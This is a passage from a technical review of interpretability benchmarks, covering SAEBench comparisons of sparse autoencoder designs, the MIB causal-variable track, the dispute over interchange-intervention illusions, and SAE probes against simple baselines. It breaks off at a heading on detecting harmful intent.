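| Unlearning | no clear winner | – |

On loss recovered at an L0 below 100, the designs ranked, from best to worst, BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500 most of the gaps closed, and only p-annealing and ReLU still scored lower. Although Matryoshka ranked fifth at low L0, it beat the other designs by 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR. Gated SAEs also beat p-annealing on loss recovered but had more absorption. These reversals are good evidence that the plot of reconstruction against sparsity can't replace the other tests.

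The five wins out of eight amount to fewer than five independent pieces of evidence, because sparse probing, SCR and TPP all use the same biographies and Amazon reviews, and SCR and TPP also rank and delete latents in nearly the same way. The benchmark and the Matryoshka design also share two authors, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, so a replication by an unconnected group would be useful.

Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 40. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, and BatchTopK explained 72%. The Matryoshka SAE's absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK used three. At higher L0 values, the two harmed the language model's predictions about equally, even though the Matryoshka SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately. Bussmann and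 colleagues think this may mean that the Matryoshka latents capture more of what the model uses. The two had similar autointerp scores, and the Matryoshka SAE took roughly 50% longer to train.

### Why nested dictionaries might help

The explanation that both papers offer is that an ordinary SAE gains by dropping general latents in favour of narrow ones, and that the nested design removes much of this gain. The Matryoshka loss is

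L = sum over m of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. On Gemma-2-2B, m took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The SAE chooses its active latents once, for the whole dictionary, and then adds up their contributions group by group.

The word "short" from the absorption test illustrates the effect of this change. Its activation was s + t, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and t is the direction for the rest of the word. Suppose there are just two nested dictionaries, with the general S latent in the inner one and the latent for "short" only in the outer one.

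| | Error of inner dictionary | Error of full dictionary | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| S latent fires, "short" latent adds only t | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| S latent stays silent, "short" latent adds s + t | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary SAE's loss counts only the error of the full dictionary. That error is zero in both rows, so training favors the second row, which uses one fewer active latent. The Matryoshka loss also counts the error of the inner dictionary, which absorption increases by 1. Whether that increase outweighs the benefit of freeing a latent depends on how much the latent could reduce the error on another token.

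The same arithmetic explains why Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct a little worse, because they use active latents for general concepts that the narrow latents could have covered. It also suggests that nesting does nothing to keep a general latent and a narrow one apart when both are in the same group, since every dictionary that contains one also contains the other. More than half of the latents in the Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma-2-2B are in the last group.

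Bussmann and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data built from a tree of known features. An ordinary SAE's general latents did not fire whenever a more specific feature was present, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both the specific latents and a general one that still fired on the names.

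The mechanism is well supported for absorption, but it is less clear that it explains the Matryoshka SAE's lead on other metrics. *C²R*, the training penalty that reduced splitting and absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, barely changed that SAE's RAVEL score. If less absorption were the reason for the Matryoshka SAE's better RAVEL score, we would expect *C²R* to have raised the BatchTopK SAE's score too. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nested training doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

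### What happens in wider dictionaries

When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000, loss recovered and autointerp generally rose for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR, measured with 20 latents deleted, fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, larger SAEs also had better loss recovered and autointerp but worse absorption, SCR and TPP on both Gemma models.

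One would expect a larger dictionary to give better reconstruction, but there are exceptions. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on attention outputs in a small Qwen model and found that SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less reliably than those with 16,000. They suspect that feature splitting and absorption are the cause.

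Autointerp scores may rise with dictionary width partly because latents in wider dictionaries fire less often. At the same L0, the average latent in a dictionary of 65,000 fires a quarter as often as in one of 16,000. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) found that latents that fire less often get somewhat better autointerp scores.

A plain average over latents also gives little weight to the ones that contribute the most activation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of SAEs, including the SAEBench suite. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs they supplied more than 30%. The latents with the largest shares were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. *SAEBench* samples 1,000 latents for autointerp, so in an SAE with 65,000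 latents, the sample has only about a one in seven chance of including any of those ten.

Karvonen and colleagues concluded that splitting or absorption probably caused the fall in SCR, and that deleting a fixed number of latents did not. A fixed number could lower the score of a larger SAE. Suppose 20 latents carry the gender cue in an SAE with 16,000 latents, and each splits into four in an SAE with 65,000. Deleting 20 latents then removes the whole cue from the first SAE and a quarter of it from the second, even if both separate gender from profession equally well. But when the researchers repeated the comparison with 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 deletions, most designs still did worse at the larger width.

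The test is inconclusive. At every budget, it deletes the same number of latents from both SAEs, so the wider one loses a quarter as large a share of its dictionary. A fairer check would compare 20 deletions in the narrow SAE with 80 in the wide one. The ReLU SAE also improved on SCR with width in this test, although it has no nested structure, which is some evidence against the claim that only Matryoshka gains. It started from the lowest scores, so it may have had the most room to improve. Whichever explanation is right, someone who has to read the latents before deleting them has considerably more work with 80 than with 20.

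Short training is another possible culprit, because all widths got the same 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 80, that gives the average latent about 10 million activations in a dictionary of 4,000 and about 600,000 in one of 65,000. But more data may not help. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores for BatchTopK SAEs with 64,000 latents on Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model, at an L0 of about 86:

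| Training tokens | Loss recovered | 1 − absorption | SCR | TPP | Probing, one latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.282 | 0.303 | 0.703 |
| 500 million | 0.989 | 0.880 | 0.180 | 0.247 | 0.669 |

With a hundred times more data, reconstruction improved but the other four scores fell. In Karvonen and colleagues' own TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents, by contrast, many metrics reached most of their final level by 50 million tokens and then rose slowly. The two results may differ because of the width, the model or the design. The first result does not support the idea that wide SAEs score badly because their training was too short.

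### Results that fit the benchmark's purpose badly

No level of sparsity was best on every metric. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, and advise anyone testing a new design to train it at several L0 values between 20 and 200. Otherwise the design might score higher only because it has more active latents than the SAE it is compared with.

TPP scores, like RAVEL scores, are highest at an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the reason is that very sparse codes squeeze several concepts into one latent. SCR scores don't follow the same pattern, although they should if this explanation is right, since SCR deletes latents by almost the same rule as TPP. At least one of the two metrics must therefore depend on something besides how well the SAE separates concepts. Above an L0 of 200, the Matryoshka SAE often no longer leads, so the choice of the best design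 depends partly on which L0 range one regards as normal.

Sparse probing hardly distinguishes the SAEs. Scores fell in a narrow band across designs, widths and sparsities, and Gao and colleagues had already called their own version of the test, with 61 datasets, quite noisy. The highest scores for a single latent came from ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200, although the ReLU design did worst on most other metrics. SAE latents do beat single coordinates of the residual stream, which reach an accuracy of only 0.65. Averaging over more tasks may make the scores steadier. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* uses 113 tasks and reports average scores of 0.765 with one latent and 0.810 with five, varying by 0.004 or less between training runs.

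The rankings also did not carry over to the smaller language model. Reconstruction results on Pythia-160M were similar to those on Gemma-2-2B, but SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption showed quite different patterns, and the Matryoshka lead on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues think that a model this small represents professions and spelling too weakly for the tests to work. That is plausible, and it was a reason for them to concentrate on Gemma-2-2B, so the main result rests largely on one layer of one model. The Gemma Scope SAEs cover more layers, and their scores varied a good deal between layers. For instance, unlearning scores were close to zero at the last layer tested in both Gemma models, whatever the SAE width.

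Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines outperform SAEs on several tasks, including RAVEL, where the supervised skyline does better. In sparse probing, the SAEs' advantage over principal components is much smaller with one latent than with five. Karvonen and colleagues kept such tasks to cover a wide range of properties, and describe probing and absorption as diagnostic. SAEs look best on autointerp, where the Gemma Scope latents clearly beat MLP neurons, principal components and residual stream coordinates. An SAE that ranks high in the suite is therefore better than other SAEs, but it may still be worse than a simpler method on some tasks.

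### New designs and new releases

Papers on SAE training soon adopted the suite. *Feature Hedging* (2025), for example, mainly uses the suite's default settings. Many new designs aim to reduce absorption, probably because absorption scores differ so much.

In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) add a penalty that pushes the directions of different latents apart. Compared with traditional SAEs, they report 65% less absorption, 15% less feature composition (the merging of independent concepts, as in "red triangle"), a 6% improvement on SCR and similar results on other tasks. The absorption figure is substantial, although the Matryoshka SAE reduced absorption by about 90%, from 0.49 to 0.05, in a different comparison. The SCR gain could be very small. Chanin gives a score of 0.287 for the standard Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents when ten are deleted. A relative gain of 6%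 on that score would be less than 0.02, which would need to be checked across several training runs.

Bussmann and colleagues measured composition by how similar each latent's direction is to its nearest neighbour's, and *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes another hierarchical design, uses the same measure. A penalty on similar directions improves this score almost by construction, whether or not the latents match the model's features any better.

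In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) let latents take negative values, so a single latent can be positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They report better results than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs across four language models and seven probing and steering tasks. They did not compare it with the Matryoshka SAE, even though that design had led on most of SAEBench's concept tests months earlier. The results suggest that negative values may help TopK and JumpReLU designs, but they don't establish whether the resulting SAE is the best available.

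Authors can also choose which of the eight metrics to emphasize, so a design that does well on two or three can look like an advance. Zhang and Wang object that nobody has said what single goal the metrics serve, so it is unclear which failures matter. They propose deriving the tests from the goal of finding a set of latents that can serve as the basic units of an explanation.

The large public releases of SAEs have mostly relied on other evidence. *Gemma Scope 2* provides SAEs for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its evaluation covers reconstruction, how often latents fire, and autointerp, but not absorption, SCR, TPP or RAVEL. McDougall and colleagues write that there is still no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality, and three of them (McDougall, Conmy and Nanda) also co-wrote *SAEBench*. However, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that they trained the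 SAEs with a version of the Matryoshka loss because of the evidence that it reduces absorption.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers TopK SAEs for seven Qwen models and presents applications as evidence that they are useful, such as suppressing a Chinese-language latent when a model slips into Chinese while answering in English. In another 2026 release for Qwen models, He and colleagues cite *SAEBench* but evaluate their SAEs by reconstruction and by steering a model towards refusing requests. They chose JumpReLU because earlier work had found it slightly better than Gated and TopK SAEs at balancing reconstruction against sparsity, though Karvonen and colleagues had found that balance to be a poor guide to the other metrics.

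## MIB: finding where a model stores a variable

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger, Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether a method can find where a language model stores a particular variable. The benchmark changes the activation at the location the method identifies and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. *SAEBench* instead tests a sparse autoencoder at a layer the experimenter has chosen.

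MIB has two tracks. In the circuit localization track, a method picks out the components and connections, together called a circuit, that a model needs for a task. MIB replaces the activations outside the circuit with those from a different input. It then measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, for circuits of nine sizes between 0.1% and 50% of the model. The other track, causal variable localization, tests featurizers such as SAEs.

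### A causal model and a location

Each task in the causal variable track comes with a causal model, a small program that solves the task by computing named intermediate variables. The benchmark's multiple-choice questions are about the colours of objects and include all the information needed to answer them. One prompt states that a box is brown, asks for its colour, and offers A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (brown). The causal model first finds the position of the right choice (fourth) and then looks up the letter at that position (D).

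Suppose someone claims to have found where a language model keeps the position. An invented second prompt, in which the box is red, labels its choices K, L, M and N and lists red second. The test then goes as follows:

1. Run the causal model on the first prompt, but set the position to its value from the second prompt. The program now answers B.
2. Do an interchange intervention on the language model, with the first prompt as the base and the second as the source, swapping the coordinates that supposedly hold the position at the claimed layer and token.
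3. Count a success if the language model also answers B.

The model would answer L if the coordinates held the letter, and would still answer D if they held nothing relevant. The score is the share of prompt pairs on which the language model and the causal model give the same answer after the same swap. MIB calls this score faithfulness, and others call it interchange intervention accuracy.

The arithmetic task uses the same design to test for the carried one in two-digit addition. The answer to 13 + 25 is 38. Replacing its carry with the carry from 17 + 26 should change the answer to 48, whereas copying everything from the second sum would change it to 43.

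A submission to MIB consists of a featurizer, its inverse, the coordinates that hold the variable, and the token at which to intervene. The five tasks are multiple choice, arithmetic, grade-school science questions, indirect object identification (IOI), and part of RAVEL. In IOI, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model must complete the sentence with "Mary". The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small, and MIB uses each model only on tasks where it is at least 75% accurate.

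The track uses the continent, country and language of cities from RAVEL, with 100,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. It leaves out the other 20 attributes, including all those of verbs. It reports one accuracy instead of separate Cause and Isolation scores. Swapping the whole activation gives an average accuracy between 45% and 53%, so the answer should probably stay the same in many of the pairs, as in RAVEL.

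### DAS, neurons and SAE latents

Mueller and colleagues found that DAS, the supervised search for a subspace to swap, did best, and that SAE latents did no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reprints most of the scores. The table shows the Llama-3.1 scores in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in parentheses. A trained binary mask selects which neurons (the raw coordinates of the activation), principal components or SAE latents to use.

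| Featurizer | Continent | Country | Language | Carry | Answer position | Answer letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 54 (65) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) |
| Neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 47 (58) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) |
| SAE latents | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) | 38 (55) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) |
| Principal components | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) | 37 (56) | 53 (74) | 65 (99) |
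| Whole activation | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) | 35 (45) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) |

MIB reports scores for both neurons and SAE latents on twelve combinations of model and variable, using Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. Averaged across layers, SAE latents scored 1 to 12 points lower than neurons in all twelve. At the best layer, they scored higher in three, by one point each time. This agrees with Chaudhary and Geiger's results on GPT-2, where public SAEs had no consistent advantage over neurons.

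For the answer letter, choosing the right location can be enough. Swapping the whole activation at the best layer gives the right letter every time, so a featurizer cannot improve the score there. The answer position is harder on Llama-3.1, where swapping the whole activation reaches only 68% at its best layer and DAS reaches 91%. On Qwen-2.5, swapping the whole activation reaches 99%, perhaps because at one layer the activation already carries the position but not yet the letter.

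Averaging over layers is an odd way to score localisation because it penalises a faithful method for failing in early layers when the variable is absent from them. The best-layer score avoids this problem but doesn't measure how well a method distinguishes the right layer from the wrong ones.

For the carry in Gemma-2, DAS averaged 31%, below the 33% for neurons, and its best layer reached 35%, the same as the whole activation. Scores like these could mean either that the featurizer missed the carry or that Gemma-2 adds numbers without computing a carry as a separate quantity. In the second case, the causal model is wrong and no featurizer should succeed.

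### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran an open competition on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Combining several rankings of the connections, or dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples, improved on the baselines for some models and tasks. One team entered the causal variable track, with two extensions of DAS. The first passes the features through a small neural network with non-linear functions. The second, called orthogonal, replaces the network with a single non-linear function, tanh, which squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1.

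Both brought large gains on the RAVEL data, but Arad and colleagues report these results only for Llama-3.1. Scores are again averages over layers, with the best layer's score in parentheses.

| Variable (Llama-3.1) | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
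| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Answer position | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Answer letter | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |

The gains on multiple choice are small, and the task has only 110 training examples and 50 questions in each test set, so a difference of a few points means little. There was no gain on arithmetic. The improvement of 8 to 12 points on RAVEL is too large to dismiss, but its cause is unclear. The version with the network did no better than the one without, so the extra expressive power apparently did not help.

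Arad and colleagues also describe the network as active only during training. If so, the featurizer that MIB scored may have been linear, and the non-linear step may only have helped training find a better subspace. They still warn that non-linear featurizers can find features that are not in the model, and they ask for more controls before anyone concludes that the new methods have isolated variables the model uses.

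### Success through a dormant pathway

The warning is part of an older dispute about whether a successful swap shows where a model stores a variable. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that it does not necessarily show this, even when the featurizer is linear. Swapping along a direction can succeed because the direction combines a part that tracks the variable but is disconnected from the output with a normally dormant part that can affect the output.

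Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only the third hidden value carries x to the output, since the first has no effect on the output and the second is always zero. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out the third value. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the patch had replaced the third value. The difference in the first value set the size of the change, and the change affected the output by making the second value nonzero, which never happens when the network runs normally.

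Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI sentences. Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to decide which name to give. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing. It expands the activation to 3,072 numbers and then compresses it to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the larger space cannot influence anything later.

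They used DAS to look for a single direction that carries the signal, once inside this MLP and once in the residual stream after layer 8. Then they removed the part of each direction that is disconnected from the relevant later computation and patched again with what remained. The first column of numbers shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, on average. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

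| What the patch replaces | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that cannot affect the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect without such a part. Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Ordinary overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

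They saw a stronger version in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, when they patched facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Directions in the MLPs often switched the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. This may also explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that does not seem to store it.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked on DAS, replied within two months in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third hidden value carries the signal. But the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching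 from 5 into 1 along the second part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the intended change, so by this test the one correct direction would count as an illusion.

The algebra is right, and Makelov and colleagues had noted that the roles of the three directions in the toy network are artificial, since a rotation can exchange them. They had more evidence in GPT-2, where the MLP direction failed the removal test, replacing the whole MLP had no useful effect, and earlier work on the circuit had found hardly any role for this MLP. They concede that the MLP could contain two real representations of the signal that cancel each other out, but find it implausible that this would happen in every MLP between two components that communicate.

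Wu and colleagues also dispute that DAS found anything in the MLP. Its intervention there flipped 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they count as a failed search. They point out that measuring the share of the preference removed can be misleading, because lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half of the preference without changing any answer. But GPT-2 typically favours the right name much more strongly, by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that preference, measured in log-odds, leaves about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, and that three like it would change the answer.

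The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce the second fact's answer, so its success is weak evidence of where the model stores facts in general.

When Wu and colleagues reran the IOI experiment, intervening on the residual stream flipped 70% of answers and intervening on the MLP flipped 4%, so the two groups agree on the measurements. Geiger is also an author of the 2024 conference version of the paper he had criticised, which suggests that the disagreement was narrower than the word "illusion" implies.

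Two aspects of MIB's design make the dispute less damaging to it. The benchmark counts changed answers, so the MLP direction would have scored close to zero. Its featurizers also work mainly on the residual stream, where no earlier component can send information around the patch at a given token. Neither rules out the problem, because *RAVEL* and MIB both let DAS use many dimensions, and *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps link causally unrelated features to imitate a variable. In one of its tasks, the map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

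### Featurizers that can find anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that if a featurizer can be any invertible function, almost any network can match almost any algorithm for the task it solves. The proof assumes that different inputs always give different activations, that every answer has some activation that produces it, and that the algorithm's steps can be laid out in order along the network's layers. It also assumes a countable set of inputs, which holds for text.

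The box question shows roughly how this can happen. Because every prompt has its own activation, a flexible enough featurizer can identify the prompt, compute the position of the right choice, and store that position in one coordinate and the prompt's identity in the others. Swapping that coordinate with another prompt's can then create a combination that no real prompt produces. The featurizer's inverse may map this combination to any unused activation, including one that makes the model answer B. The swap then succeeds even if the language model never computes a position, because the featurizer computes it instead.

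Sutter and colleagues compared raw neurons, rotations and an invertible neural network as featurizers to see whether training finds such maps in practice. One task was to judge whether two pairs of inputs both contain equal values or both contain unequal values, written (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). In a small network trained on this task, rotations found the two inner equalities easily in early layers and much less well in the third. With the invertible network, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it could no longer be used to tell where the network held the equalities. The most complex featurizer also exceeded 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

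The same thing happened with IOI in Pythia models, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the first or the second name was repeated. An eight-layer invertible network reached almost 100% on a model with 410 million parameters at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. It reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

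However, neither rotations nor the invertible network did better than about 50% with an algorithm that copies the first input and computes the rest in a single step, probably because the featurizer was still too small. The featurizer for IOI failed on test sentences with names that were absent from training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs.

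### Limits that would make a score informative

The theorem does not apply if only linear featurizers are allowed. On Pythia, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly as the model improved, as expected if they were finding something the model had learned. Their accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own, however. The restriction to linear featurizers may matter little for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a causal variable that a large pretrained language model represents non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do have such variables. But if a large language model has one, a linear method will miss it and wrongly indicate that the model lacks the variable.

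Linear maps also differ in flexibility. DAS uses rotations, which preserve lengths and angles, but *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines it with any invertible matrix, which can also stretch and skew the space. *Parasite Features* finds that rotations fail on some tasks that need more flexibility, but that adding a general linear map makes spurious pathways more likely, so the trade-off arises even with linear maps.

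Another check is to train the same featurizer on a copy of the language model with random weights. If it scores 100% there, a score of 100% on the real model is no evidence about what that model learned. Researchers had the same problem with probes, which are classifiers that read concepts from activations. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, or plotting its accuracy against its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues note that this never led to an agreed way to choose between a simple probe and a more accurate one.

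Testing on new content is easier to build into a benchmark. MIB's hidden IOI test already uses names and objects that do not appear in its public data, which should catch featurizers that memorise names. A test on unseen cities would similarly check the shared task's gains on RAVEL. Such tests would not catch every problem, since the direction Makelov and colleagues found in the MLP kept its effect on new names.

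The least flexible option is to fix the featurizer before anyone chooses the task. An SAE's dictionary is fixed in this way, so only the mask can adapt to the causal model's answers. A high SAE score is therefore less likely than a high DAS score to come from fitting those answers. But this lack of flexibility does not explain why SAE latents scored below raw neurons, which are also fixed in advance.

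## Probing and steering against simple baselines

SAE latents did no better than raw neurons on MIB. But someone with a practical task may not care how well a method recovers a model's variables, as long as it does the job better than the alternatives. Researchers have looked for such an advantage mainly in probing (detecting something from a model's activations, such as whether a user wants help with a crime) and steering (editing the activations so that a chosen concept appears in the output). Neither task needs an SAE, because logistic regression on the raw activations makes a good probe, and a prompt can often get the model to produce the chosen concept.

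### Probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. One is to tell whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Harder ones include judging whether a headline ran on the front page, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran most tests on Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. The main results also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

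Each probe uses only the activation at the last token of a text. The SAE probes work much like k-sparse probing in *SAEBench*, but with 16 or 128 latents. Five ordinary methods use the raw activation: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

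With plenty of clean data the ordinary probes ought to win, because the latents can't contain more information than the activation they came from. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help when the data are poor. A classifier with about 3,500 inputs can find many accidental patterns in 30 examples, while one that sees only a few meaningful latents has less room to go wrong. They therefore made the tasks harder in four ways:

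- Scarce data: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Class imbalance: between 5% and 95% of the examples are positive.
- Label noise: up to half of the training labels are flipped.
- Covariate shift: on eight datasets, the test examples differ in kind from the training examples. For instance, they are in another language, or have cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

### Adding a tool to the toolbox

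In an earlier version of the study, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels compared SAE probes directly with the best ordinary probe. The SAE probe did better 27% of the time, and 35% of the time when there were fewer than 34 training examples. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to the methods practitioners use.

A win rate can't support that conclusion, because a practitioner has to choose a probe before seeing the test results. Suppose an SAE probe beats the best ordinary probe by 0.02 on 27 of 100 datasets and loses by 0.02 on the other 73. Always choosing the better probe would raise the average score by 0.0054. But suppose the SAE probe scores higher on the validation data for 20 datasets, and is better on the test data for only 8 of them. Choosing by validation score then changes the average by (8 − 12) × 0.02 / 100 = −0.0008, a slight loss compared with always using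 the ordinary probe. Noise alone also produces wins, since two equally good probes would each score higher about half the time.

The later paper therefore measures what SAE probes add to the toolbox, in a test that Kantamneni and colleagues call the "quiver of arrows":

1. Train the ordinary probes, pick the one with the best validation score, and record its test score.
2. Add the SAE probes to the candidates, pick again by validation score, and record the test score of the new choice.
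3. Subtract the first test score from the second.

In standard conditions, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. With scarce or unbalanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on up to 40 tasks, but the average test score still did not improve meaningfully.

This test can favour SAE probes in two ways. Adding several of them at once raises the chance that one does well on the validation data by luck, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge. With very few examples, many methods also reach a perfect validation score, and the study breaks such ties in favour of the SAE, so in the scarcest settings the test picks SAE probes by default. But the SAE probes also scored lower on average in a direct comparison, so the toolbox design does not explain the negative result. In a comment on *takeaways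 from our recent work on sae probing*, a reader objects that a concept may have its own latent at some other layer, and that at layer 20 an ordinary probe can still combine many weak clues while a sparse probe cannot. Choosing the layer separately for each method would settle this.

Label noise and covariate shift make the validation data misleading, so the paper compares one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average in both conditions. For label noise, this reverses the most promising early result, in which SAE probes won on more than 60% of datasets at the highest noise levels. Both comparisons were direct, so the toolbox test can't explain the reversal. However, the later comparison used a different set of tasks, different regularisation and an SAE with 16,000 latents instead of a million, so the evidence against SAEs is weaker for noisy labels than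 for the other conditions.

One latent illustrates the failure under covariate shift. It identified English texts containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly (AUC 0.99), but on French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Kantamneni and Engels attribute this to SAE training data that were mostly English. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" is too broad for this latent, and an autointerp test on English text would not reveal the problem.

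### Gains that shrank against better baselines

Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage on one dataset about bioweapons for SAE probes that used each latent's largest value across all tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets. The share on which SAE probes beat last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

The Anthropic comparison had given the baseline the same treatment, taking the largest value of each raw coordinate. This makes little sense for coordinates that have no meaning of their own, and it worked poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, which learns two vectors, q and v. If xₜ is the activation at token t, the probe's output is

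sum over t of wₜ × (xₜ · v), where the weights wₜ are a softmax of xₜ · q

so q determines which tokens matter and v reads the concept from them. With this baseline available, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

SAE probes also seemed at first to be good at finding faults in datasets. When the task was to tell ChatGPT's writing from human writing, the best latent fired mainly on punctuation, which led the researchers to notice that the AI texts ended with a period more often. On CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent flagged as ungrammatical some sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical, such as "He will can go". A majority vote of three language models disagreed with CoLA's labels on a quarter of the sentences. On those sentences, this latent was far more accurate than logistic regression. But the two were about equally accurate over the whole test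 set, so the latent must have made more mistakes than logistic regression on the correctly labelled sentences.

Logistic regression also revealed both faults once the researchers looked at the sentences and tokens it responded to most. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels still regard this kind of work as the best remaining case for SAEs. The faults were considerably easier to find with labelled latents, and an ordinary probe might miss a spurious cue that is only second or third in importance. They suggest a test with a time limit, which nobody had run when they wrote.

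The study also used the *SAEBench* autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B to check whether newer designs make better probes. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Detecting harmful intent

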